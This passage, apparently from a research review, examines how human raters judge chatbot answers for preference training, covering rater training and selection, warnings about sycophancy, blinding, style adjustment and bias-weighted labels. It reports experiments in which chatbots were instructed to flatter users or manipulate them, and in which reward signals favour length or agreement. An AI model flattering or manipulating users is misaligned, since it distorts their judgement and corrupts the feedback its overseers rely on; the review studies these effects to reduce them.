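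The wording experiment gives some idea of how much the question alone can change judgements. Nine people in each group had no training in either rule. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with the score rule by about ten points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not raise agreement with the regret rule.

The team then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. They tried one question meant to favour good decisions and another meant to favour good expected results, but neither significantly increased how well the labels matched its intended rule. The question about expected results, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved labels toward the regret rule instead. Rewording a question takes little effort, but a developer would have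 to test each new wording to see how it affects the labels.

People who saw the relevant numbers on the screen followed the rules about as closely as those who had been trained, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. For text, a comparable aid might be a list of the claims in each answer with fact-check results beside them. But a program can calculate the game's numbers exactly from its scoring system, and advice about a family quarrel has no scoring system.

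Labels that followed a rule more closely did not always produce a better model. The researchers used the labels to reconstruct the game's scoring system, then had a program find the best way to play under it. With the regret rule, labels from trained people led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's labels did in both games. With the score rule, labels from trained people led to better play in the new game but worse play in the original one, even though they fitted the rule much better.

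Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to a limit on what can be learned from such labels. Adding one point to the value of every move raises the scores of any two equally long paths by the same amount, so labels based on the score so far don't change. But if each move earns a point instead of losing one, the van does best by driving around forever. The raters followed the rule they were taught, but the rule was flawed. A rubric for text could fail in a similar way if raters learned to apply it consistently but it left out something important, such as whether a frank answer is also useful.

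### Opinions and the knowledge that labels train an AI

Raters had no personal stake in the right answer in the van game, but they often do when they compare answers about immigration or abortion. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) studied crowdworkers who labelled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. According to *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, and so did experienced workers. Someone who agrees with a slanted statement may well mistake it for fact. This is the form of agreeableness bias that raters find hardest to notice in themselves, and long experience does not seem to remove it.

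*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes how to measure the problem by recording workers' own opinions on each topic and comparing them with their labels. A developer could do this before and after rater training. If the training made raters less biased toward answers that agree with their own views, raters on opposite sides of an issue would give more similar labels afterwards. Raters could not easily produce this result just by becoming more suspicious of everything, although they might still share biases unrelated to the issue.

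Raters also usually know that their work will shape a model, and this may change their choices before any training starts. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. They ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play.

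People playing a game were more likely to hold out for a fair share if they believed they were training an AI, even when this cost them a few dollars. According to WashU, the researchers' university, they continued to do so after being told that their decisions were no longer training anything. These participants seem to have been setting an example for the AI instead of just playing the game.

A rater who thinks chatbots are too soft on people might choose the blunter answer to make the model blunter, even if the gentler answer is more accurate. Training raters about the dangers of flattery could strengthen that motive, because it shows them what kind of model the developer wants. Researchers testing such training should therefore tell the trained group and the control group the same things about how their labels will be used. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of knowing that an AI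 will learn from the labels for an effect of the training.

### Selection or training?

Developers usually select raters and train them at the same time, so they cannot tell from the final team's good labels whether selection or training produced them. The freelancers who were good at spotting AI text had no training. Luck probably does not explain their success, since the researchers recruited four of the five for their backgrounds before seeing them judge any articles. They did have daily contact with the material, and a developer can screen applicants for that experience more easily than it can provide it in a short training session.

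*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the technology company Yandex, offers a more direct comparison. Two groups marked errors in 600 translations from English into Russian. The experts were professional translators who had passed an interview and a test in which they corrected translations and checked facts in the source. The assessors were native Russian speakers who had proved their English in a standardised test. They did not need a background in translation and did not take the correction test. Both groups received the same training materials and joined a calibration session, where they reviewed annotated examples and discussed difficult cases.

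The researchers used two experts' marks on each translation as the reference. The table compares a third expert and the assessors with this reference. Assessors judged the translations of a passage either side by side or one at a time.

| | Experts | Assessors, side by side | Assessors, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference errors found | 46.8% | 39.3% | 31.8% |
| Serious reference errors found | 65.3% | 55.7% | 49.8% |
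| Marks that matched a reference error | 44.3% | 47.1% | 46.4% |
| Better translation identified | 75.3% | 68.0% | 65.0% |

The last row is the closest to a preference label. Assessors had the same training materials as the experts, but even when they also worked side by side like the experts, they agreed with the reference on about 22 fewer pairs out of 300. They also missed more errors, including serious ones, though the errors they did mark were slightly more likely to match the reference.

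The selection test may not explain the whole difference. The experts had years of professional experience, earned about twice as much per hour, and spent a median of 14 minutes on each passage, compared with five for the assessors. The reference also came from other experts, so it favoured people who shared those experts' habits and background. An assessor who noticed a real error that translators tend to forgive would have lost marks for it.

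Assessors also found another 7.5% of the reference errors when they viewed translations side by side instead of one at a time. That gain is as large as the remaining gap between them and the experts. The layout made less difference when they chose the better translation. It accounted for three points there, while the gap to the experts was more than seven.

The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show what the training contributed. The researchers also found that annotators in an annual public evaluation campaign had marked only 12.3% of the errors in the experts' reference. But annotators in the 2025 campaign spent around 68 seconds on each English–Russian passage and followed a different procedure that asks for less detail. Time and instructions could explain much of why the campaign's annotators found so few errors. The experts themselves found fewer than half of the errors other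 experts had marked, even after a demanding selection process, structured training and a calibration session.

Selecting which annotators to keep can also change labels without making them more accurate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from data about harmful content. For 18.6% of prompts, the majority verdict on whether the content was harmful flipped, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators had leaned in one direction, so their errors did not cancel out.

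Removing inconsistent raters would help if they had been clicking carelessly, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers do not express a real preference. But a filter for consistency would also keep anyone who always chose the more flattering answer.

How a developer should select raters depends on what it wants from them. OpenAI hired people for InstructGPT partly because they agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic's early project selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets Anthropic's approach as looking for people who think well about complex questions, so that their judgements can serve as evidence about what is helpful or harmful. If a confident tone also sways the researchers, selecting raters who agree with them will favour people with the same weakness, and training raters with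 the researchers' answers will reinforce it.

A developer with plenty of applicants could measure the effects of strict hiring and training separately. It would test everyone on pairs with known answers, hire samples of those who passed and those who failed, and train a random half of each group. All four groups would then label the same new pairs, including some in which the agreeable answer is better. If the trained raters who had failed the test caught up with the untrained ones who had passed, training would substitute for strict hiring. If they stayed far behind, the developer would do better to spend the money on finding people who already check what they read.

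## Do warnings and lessons about flattery change how people rate it?

People who read a warning about flattery trust a flattering chatbot a little less and sometimes rate its answers slightly lower, but warnings have not clearly weakened flattery's influence on their opinions. Short warnings have worked much better against chatbots that argue with people's political views. Lessons that go further than a warning have so far not made people's final answers more accurate.

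The participants in these experiments were all users judging their own conversations, not paid raters judging a stranger's. In several experiments, they scored quality or trust much as a rater would, so the results can show whether knowing about sycophancy changes such scores. The experiments are most relevant to setups like Anthropic's early one, where crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages. They can't show how well people choose between two answers, because each user talked to only one chatbot.

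### A warning above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. Everyone talked to the same version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that people trusted and preferred such a chatbot even though it distorted their judgement.

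The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group saw no banner, and the second saw a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human. The third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The table shows how each banner, compared with no banner, changed people's answers after the chat, in standard deviations.

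| Measure | Plain AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its responses | Not significant | Not significant | −0.14 |
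| Belief in being right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Only the strongest warning lowered ratings of quality, the measure closest to a rater's score. The effect was small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw that banner rated the responses lower than about 56% of those who saw none. The plain label, the kind that recent legislative proposals have focused on, had no detectable effect on any measure.

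The contrast between perception and influence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The strongest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and belief in being right by 0.09, which was not. Those effects are almost the same size, so they are poor evidence that the warning changed only perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would not matter, but the 95% confidence interval for belief in being right includes reductions as large as 0.20. The result is clearer for repairing the conflict, where the strongest warning had almost no effect and the interval excludes an improvement of more than about 0.09.

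Ibrahim and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as offsetting the inflated trust that sycophancy produces. But their experiment included no frank chatbot, so it can't show how inflated the trust was or whether the same warning banner would have lowered a frank chatbot's ratings just as much. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses three models that would help settle this: one affirms the user's views, one presents several perspectives without taking sides, and one questions the user and offers counterarguments. Putting the warning above all three would show whether it made people more discerning or only more suspicious of chatbots in general.

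Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Those answers are easier to guess for a question about the chatbot's objectivity than for one about whether to apologise to your sister, so a gap between the two kinds of answer could appear even if the warning had not changed anyone's opinion of the chatbot.

Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and a warning that made them doubt this would have made their judgement worse. If participants became less convinced on average that they were right, that would show that the warning had weakened the chatbot's influence, but not that people had become more accurate.

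### Noticing flattery and resisting it

People may not notice flattery aimed at them. In a preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and others wrote of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI", according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Someone who thinks they handled a quarrel well may take a chatbot's approval as a fair description of what happened, while an outsider can see that the chatbot never asked for the other person's side.

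Recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it, though, and people can apparently resist manipulation without recognising it any better. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at set points. It might flatter them, favour a brand, imply that it had human experiences, slip in content they had not asked for, or give harmful guidance. Participants could flag any turn that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative turns. They flagged sycophancy 4.0% of the time. They followed the recommendation that came with it 77.0% of the time, a higher rate than for any other kind of manipulation.

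Human coders who checked the conversations mostly found the manipulation the researchers intended, so people looking for it could see it. A low flagging rate doesn't prove that users missed it, since they may notice flattery and not bother to report it. Following a sycophantic recommendation may also be less of a mistake if the chatbot only endorsed what the person already meant to do.

The experiment compared warnings given before the task with warnings given during it. Two groups learned about manipulative tactics in advance. Two others received an alert from a monitoring program, shown as an animated dog, whenever it detected a tactic in the chat. One group in each pair also had to respond to a prompt meant to make them think harder. A fifth group had no help.

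Live alerts without a required response were the only intervention with a significant effect, reducing compliance with manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, compliance was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that live alerts are better than advance briefings or that requiring a response made the alerts less effective. Still, an alert points to the reply that deserves suspicion, while someone briefed in advance has to find it among many useful ones.

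Compliance fell without a significant increase in awareness of manipulation. The banners had the reverse pattern, changing people's opinion of the chatbot more reliably than their behavior. But compliance was measured only for manipulative recommendations, so we can't tell whether people became better at judging its recommendations or just more reluctant to follow them.

The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about selecting raters with a test of scepticism. People who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged slightly more of the manipulation (a correlation of 0.19), but they did not follow it significantly less often (−0.07). These were exploratory results from a small sample. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering their purchases still often chose the product it promoted.

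### Lessons in using a chatbot

A longer lesson could teach people what to do about flattery besides being wary of it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people to write prompts that give a chatbot less to agree with. Their 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items in imaginary survival situations, discussed each ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They did this twice before the lesson and twice after, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of experts.

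Everyone first watched a short video about AI that also explained sycophancy. The control group of 28 then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for agreement and for their own biases. They also learned five strategies, including leaving their assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's final rankings, nor did it reduce how often the chatbot repeated items that the participant had wrongly included. It did cut by about 74%, relative to the control group, the odds that the chatbot would put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the participant had, though the confidence interval runs from 27% to 91%. The chatbot also followed the participant's order for wrong items less closely after the lesson, but the group that received the lesson had started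 out with more of this mirroring, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean.

Copying positions less often is a modest gain if the list still contains the wrong items. The experiment is also a weak test of whether learning about sycophancy helps, because both groups had seen the introductory video. It compares a detailed lesson with a brief one, and a comparison with no lesson might have shown a larger effect or none at all.

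The participants learned how to get franker answers, but most raters judge answers that already exist. A contract rater comparing two replies to the question about the oak can't rewrite the question to remove the user's mistaken belief about lightning. The strategies could help crowdworkers who write their own prompts, but developers might not want them to use these strategies, because if raters phrased every question neutrally, their labels would no longer cover the conversations in which a model is most likely to agree with the user.

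In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school students to read or not read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations about half the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

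In signal detection terms, H, the rate of accepting good answers, went down, while F, the rate of accepting bad ones, stayed about the same. This is worse than an ordinary shift in the response criterion, which would have lowered F as well. The study concerned wrong answers in general, not flattery. The lesson on how language models work gave students a reason to doubt the recommendations, but it didn't teach them to solve the puzzles, so they had no better way to check the answers.

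Research on misinformation suggests that lessons on recognising flattery may also need to remind raters to consider whether an answer is right. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies, with 7,286 participants, in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation. They became better at identifying the tactic, but they got better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

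### Warnings against political persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), however, found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a few sentences of warning reduced persuasion by about 48%. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments, one on housing policy and the other on fifteen political questions, a total of 3,208 Americans each gave an opinion on a political topic, talked to a chatbot that tried to change it, and then gave their opinion again.

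The 48% figure comes from calculating the percentage reduction separately for 32 combinations of warning and topic or persuasive style, then pooling the results. On average, people without a warning moved 8.42 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and warnings reduced that movement by 2.06 points. Dividing the second average by the first gives a reduction of about a quarter. The two methods weight the topics differently and neither is simply wrong, but only the first gives a reduction of about half. There is good evidence that the warning had some effect, especially from the housing experiment, where the result was clearest and the outcome included a decision about donating money.

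Orchinik and Rand also measured trust in generative AI before and after the chat, and the warning did not significantly reduce it. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result of the banner experiment, in which trust fell and influence hardly changed, because Orchinik and Rand asked about AI in general, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot that people had just used. Someone can decide that one chatbot is trying to manipulate them without trusting other chatbots less.

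The difference in influence is harder to explain, but the direction in which the chatbot was pushing people may account for it better than the political subject does. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against each participant's opinion, or took a random side if the participant began near the middle. Participants could resist it by keeping their original opinion. To resist a sycophantic chatbot, people have to doubt an opinion they already hold, often a pleasant one about themselves. A warning that merely made people more stubborn would therefore appear to succeed against the persuasive chatbot and fail against the sycophantic one, without improving anyone's judgement.

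Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that there are reasonable arguments on both sides of most of their topics, so their results can't show whether the warned participants ended up with better opinions. They call for research on whether warnings preserve the benefits of accurate AI. A useful test would be to give the same warning to people who reject a well-established fact and have a chatbot argue for that fact. If they resisted as firmly as the original participants resisted political persuasion, they would have learned only to resist being persuaded, whether or not the chatbot was right.

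People can benefit from an AI's advice even when it flatters them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, talking to an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. People who ignored everything a flattering chatbot told them would lose that improvement.

Another possible reason warnings fail against flattery is that they can't replace information the chatbot has left out. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies about personal conflicts mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often than non-sycophantic replies did. The chatbot in the banner experiment also had instructions not to suggest an apology or any other action unless the user asked. A banner could tell people they might be hearing only one side, but they would still have to work out the other side themselves.

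United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes an analogy that researchers have drawn with a prosecutor who selects the evidence and can secure more convictions even from a judge who knows about the selection. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor then orders a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly, but has no other evidence.

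A warned user may be in a similar position. They can rate the chatbot as biased and still be influenced by it, because agreement from a chatbot that only sometimes flatters people is still some evidence that they are right. But the analogy is limited, because the chatbot in the banner experiment was instructed to take every user's side, and a prosecutor who accused everyone would persuade no sensible judge. The banner said only that the chatbot "may" take the user's side, so users could still think they deserved its approval.

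Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that a more definite banner may not work better. In their second experiment, some participants also learned that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and which way it would argue. This specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23, which was not a significant difference.

Regular users may also already allow for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount the sycophancy they are used to and respond mainly when a chatbot exceeds it. People who used AI at least weekly benefited more from its advice, meaning that the advice did more to bring together the choices of those with opposite leanings. Such users would learn little from a banner saying that chatbots tend to agree. They would need to know that the chatbot they were using was far more agreeable than usual, as the sycophantic one in the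 banner experiment probably was.

Ibrahim and colleagues favour a different explanation, that flattery works partly through feelings. None of their warnings reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt. They cite earlier research showing that flattery between people still affects behaviour when its target recognises it as insincere. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they did not vary the feeling of being understood separately from the chatbot's arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery makes criticism easier to accept and found none. In their study, choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts.

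Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may think a general warning applies to others, or that a warning may increase people's reliance on the system by giving them a false sense that they understand it. They cite Puppart and Aru for the second idea, but the students in that study rejected more of ChatGPT's good advice after their lesson and did not rely on it more.

### From lower ratings to better labels

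Even if warnings lowered contract raters' scores as they did users', preference labels might not improve. Suppose a rater would give the flattering answer about the oak 5.5 points out of 7 and the correction 5.2. A warning that takes 0.2 points off both leaves the flattering answer ahead. A warning that takes 0.5 points off only the flattering answer reverses the label, correctly, because the tree is dangerous. But if the user had correctly said that lightning can strike twice, the same penalty could make the rater reject a correct answer for agreeing. None of the experiments with warnings about sycophancy compared the penalties for deserved and undeserved agreement.

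Raters' own mistaken beliefs may also limit the effect of a lesson about flattery. Someone who thinks that lightning never strikes the same place twice may learn to call an answer that agrees less objective, but still mark it as accurate. If the guidelines put accuracy first, as OpenAI's did in its final evaluation of InstructGPT, the rater may still prefer that answer. Reading a series of agreeable answers could also make the rater surer of the mistake, so that a later answer correcting it seems worse.

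Ratings can diverge from other outcomes even when users get no warning about flattery. In Naveed and Fain's study, users rated the objective persona lower for respect and satisfaction, but how often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between personas. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote emails about matters such as a noisy neighbour and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either. A developer with only the satisfaction scores would have learned almost nothing about which assistant had helped people write.

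To find out whether a warning has changed raters' judgement and not just their scores, a developer could ask them, before and after they read the two answers, whether the oak is a safe place to shelter and how sure they are. Some pairs would contain a flattering falsehood and others a flattering truth. If warned raters scored the falsehood lower but still believed it afterwards, the warning would not have protected them from it.

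## Do blinding and other changes to the comparison achieve more than training?

Hiding a model's name prevents its reputation from swaying raters and costs almost nothing. It does not protect them from flattery or false confidence, because those are in the answer itself. Statistical corrections can reduce the advantage that long or cheerful answers have in a ranking, but they cannot show whether an answer was right to agree with the user. Showing raters facts or criticism beside the answers probably does more to counter confident errors, but it makes every comparison more expensive. Very little evidence directly compares any of these methods with training.

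### Hiding the model's name

The best-known blinded comparison is Chatbot Arena. Visitors see answers from "Model A" and "Model B" and learn the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a model's name can matter. Each of the 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, they saw a page introducing a model from the same family, with its name and capability scores. A third of them saw the model they would actually use, a third saw a stronger one and a third a weaker one.

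Before using the model, people who expected the stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected the weaker one. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. Better answers cannot explain the remaining gap, because the people who expected too much were using weaker models on average. The quality of their finished work, graded by GPT-5, depended on the real model and not significantly on the description. Changes in people's ratings were not significantly related to the quality of their work but were closely related to whether the model had met expectations.

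This is good evidence that people should not know which model they are rating. It does not show how much blinding would improve their ratings, because everyone in the experiment saw a name. Morabito and colleagues also argue that their results cast doubt on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, but voters there don't see the names in advance, so the criticism applies only if voters can guess them.

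Other experiments have shown people the same text with and without a label. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. One passage came from the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, also found a strong preference for text labelled as human-written, even when the label was false. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people considered medical advice more empathic and reliable when they thought a human had written it, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation,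 but no easier to understand.

Blinding can also make raters easier to sway with warm language. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI responses scored 0.65 points higher than human ones for compassion when raters did not know the source, but only 0.27 points higher when they did. If some of the AI's warmth was superficial, knowing the source may have helped raters discount it. Compassion ratings have no right answer, so the experiment cannot show which set of ratings was fairer.

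All these experiments compare human authors with AI. A rater comparing two chatbots knows that machines wrote both answers, so a label would show only which company or model produced each. That might matter less than knowing whether a person or a machine wrote an answer, or more if the rater has a favourite.

Hiding a model's name doesn't remove flattery from its answer. If one answer about the oak praises the user's reasoning, raters still see that praise when the model is called "Model A". Votes on Chatbot Arena are blind, but the voters Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied still favoured agreeable answers, even when the user was wrong about morals or relationships.

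AI judges also show a bias that blinding does not remove. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. With names hidden, their bias toward their own answers was 1.24 places in a ranking of eight. Showing the names reduced it by only 0.09 places. The judges evidently favoured something in the text, and a human rater who likes one model's style could do the same without knowing which model wrote the answer.

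The text of an answer can also reveal which model wrote it. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a filter that removed conversations containing the names of models or companies. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has since added an AI classifier that finds prompts asking a model to identify itself. The site discards the votes on those prompts, fewer than 4% of the total. Neither filter can remove a recognisable style. Some of the experts in Russell and colleagues' study already knew which words OpenAI's models overuse.

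### Order, layout and the user's opinion

Developers can't hide the order of two answers, because one has to appear first or on the left, so they randomise it. Suppose raters choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time when both are equally good. If each model appears on the left in half of its comparisons, neither gains an advantage overall. But individual labels still contain errors, which add noise to the reward model's training data. Showing each pair in both orders, to different raters, would reveal this bias but would require a second label.

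Hiding differences in layout takes more work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), evaluators compared answers from four AI systems without knowing the vendors. The researchers randomised the order and built a display that gave both answers the same visual style. They treated the version with citations as secondary because the choice and style of sources might reveal the vendor. But removing everything that might identify a model can also remove evidence about its answer. Citations help evaluators check an answer, and two of the study's five questions concerned the quality of the sources and how easy the answer was to verify.

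Showing all answers in the same format could reduce raters' preference for lists, headings and bold type. It would not shorten a padded answer or make an overconfident one more cautious. It could also hide the real advantage of numbered steps in a set of instructions.

The most obvious detail to hide from raters to reduce agreeableness bias is the user's stated opinion. For example, a user might say that lightning never strikes twice and ask whether it is safe to shelter under an oak that was hit last week. If a developer showed raters only the question, they would have less reason to reward an answer for agreeing with the user. But they also couldn't tell that the user held a false belief, so they might not give an answer credit for correcting it. An answer that begins "You're right that lightning never strikes twice" would still reveal the opinion unless someone rewrote it.

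In personal advice, the user's opinion is often part of what they need help with. A rater cannot judge a reply to someone who feels guilty about a quarrel without knowing about the guilt. As a compromise, raters could judge the facts or the dispute from a neutral summary, then read the original message and judge the reply. Isley and colleagues used such neutral retellings to test whether models favoured the user, but did not test the retellings on raters. The method would not help people who judge replies to their own messages, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. It also would not remove the influence of the rater's own opinions.

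### Adjusting for style afterwards

Instead of changing what raters see, a developer can let them vote as usual and estimate how much style affected the result. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this method on the site in August 2024. The ordinary ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. The adjusted version adds terms for style. With length alone, it is:

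log(odds that A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + w × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The regression estimates the strengths and the weight w together from all the votes. Because the length difference is divided by the combined length, a 20-word difference counts for more between short answers than between long ones. Suppose w is 1 and two equally strong models give answers of 600 and 300 words. The length term is then 300/900, or 0.33, and the longer answer should win about 58% of the time. The adjusted ranking would attribute the eight percentage points above 50% to length rather than to the model's strength.

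Li and colleagues added similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

The adjustment uses real votes and costs little, but it cannot distinguish padding from useful detail. If better answers tend to be longer for reasons the regression does not measure, it counts some of their quality as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for randomised trials. The effects of style also vary by task. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard by default after finding that style affected votes differently in search.

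Arena later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. In *Sentiment Control*, an AI classifier sorted answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Adjusting for tone lowered the ranks of expressive models such as Grok-3 and raised those of plainer ones such as Claude 3.7.

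However, the researchers told the classifier to ignore the user's messages, so it could not detect whether an answer agreed with the user. A cheerful correction about lightning and a cheerful endorsement of the user's mistake would receive the same label. A developer could add a term for agreement, but this would mark down models for agreeing with users who were right. To penalise only undeserved agreement, the developer would have to find out which users were wrong.

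Improving the leaderboard also does not fix the labels used for training. To keep a reward model from learning the same preference for length, a developer would have to include a similar term in its training or change the data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their rewritten pairs.

### Discounting or discarding labels

A reward model can also pay less attention to labels that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

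P = logistic(β × (reward of answer 1 − reward of answer 2))

The logistic function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number β represents how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at higher values they choose the better answer more consistently. Developers normally use one value for every label. Horter and colleagues instead had a language model estimate the probability, D, that bias had influenced each choice, and set β accordingly:

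β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05, so the second label has very little influence on the reward model.

The method bases a label's weight on the rater's choice as well as the question. If a rater chose the correction about the oak, the label would keep nearly all its weight even though the question invited a biased answer, but a rater who chose the flattering answer would lose influence.

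Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger errors such as anchoring, in which people rely too much on the first piece of information they receive. Each question had an unbiased answer and a biased one, and they created training labels that favoured the biased one three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with equal weights reduced this to less than 2%, while training with the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%.

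The improvement is large, but no human raters took part, and the questions did not test flattery. The improvement also depended heavily on how well the AI judge recognised each kind of bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four it barely recognised. When most labels are wrong, the correct answer effectively comes from the judge, so it is unclear what the raters contribute.

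This is a serious problem for sycophancy, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial language models chose flattering answers more often than people did. A judge with this bias might give less weight to good labels. A judge that treated all agreement as suspicious, as in Programme A, would also do harm by discounting raters who had correctly agreed with the user.

Removing unreliable raters requires less knowledge of the right answers. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose filter flipped nearly a fifth of majority verdicts on harm, found that inconsistency extended beyond a few careless people. When prompts had the same meaning but different wording, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. Annotators' demographics and personalities were weak predictors of inconsistency, so a developer would have to repeat some items to identify inconsistent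 annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also point out that consistency checks cannot detect a rater who applies the wrong standard every time, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive. Training or clearer guidelines could correct that misunderstanding.

### Giving raters more to work with

Raters may judge more accurately if they have to consider accuracy separately. The evaluators of clinical AI compared answers separately on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. A developer can then decide how much each quality should count, so a pleasant tone need not offset a dangerous error.

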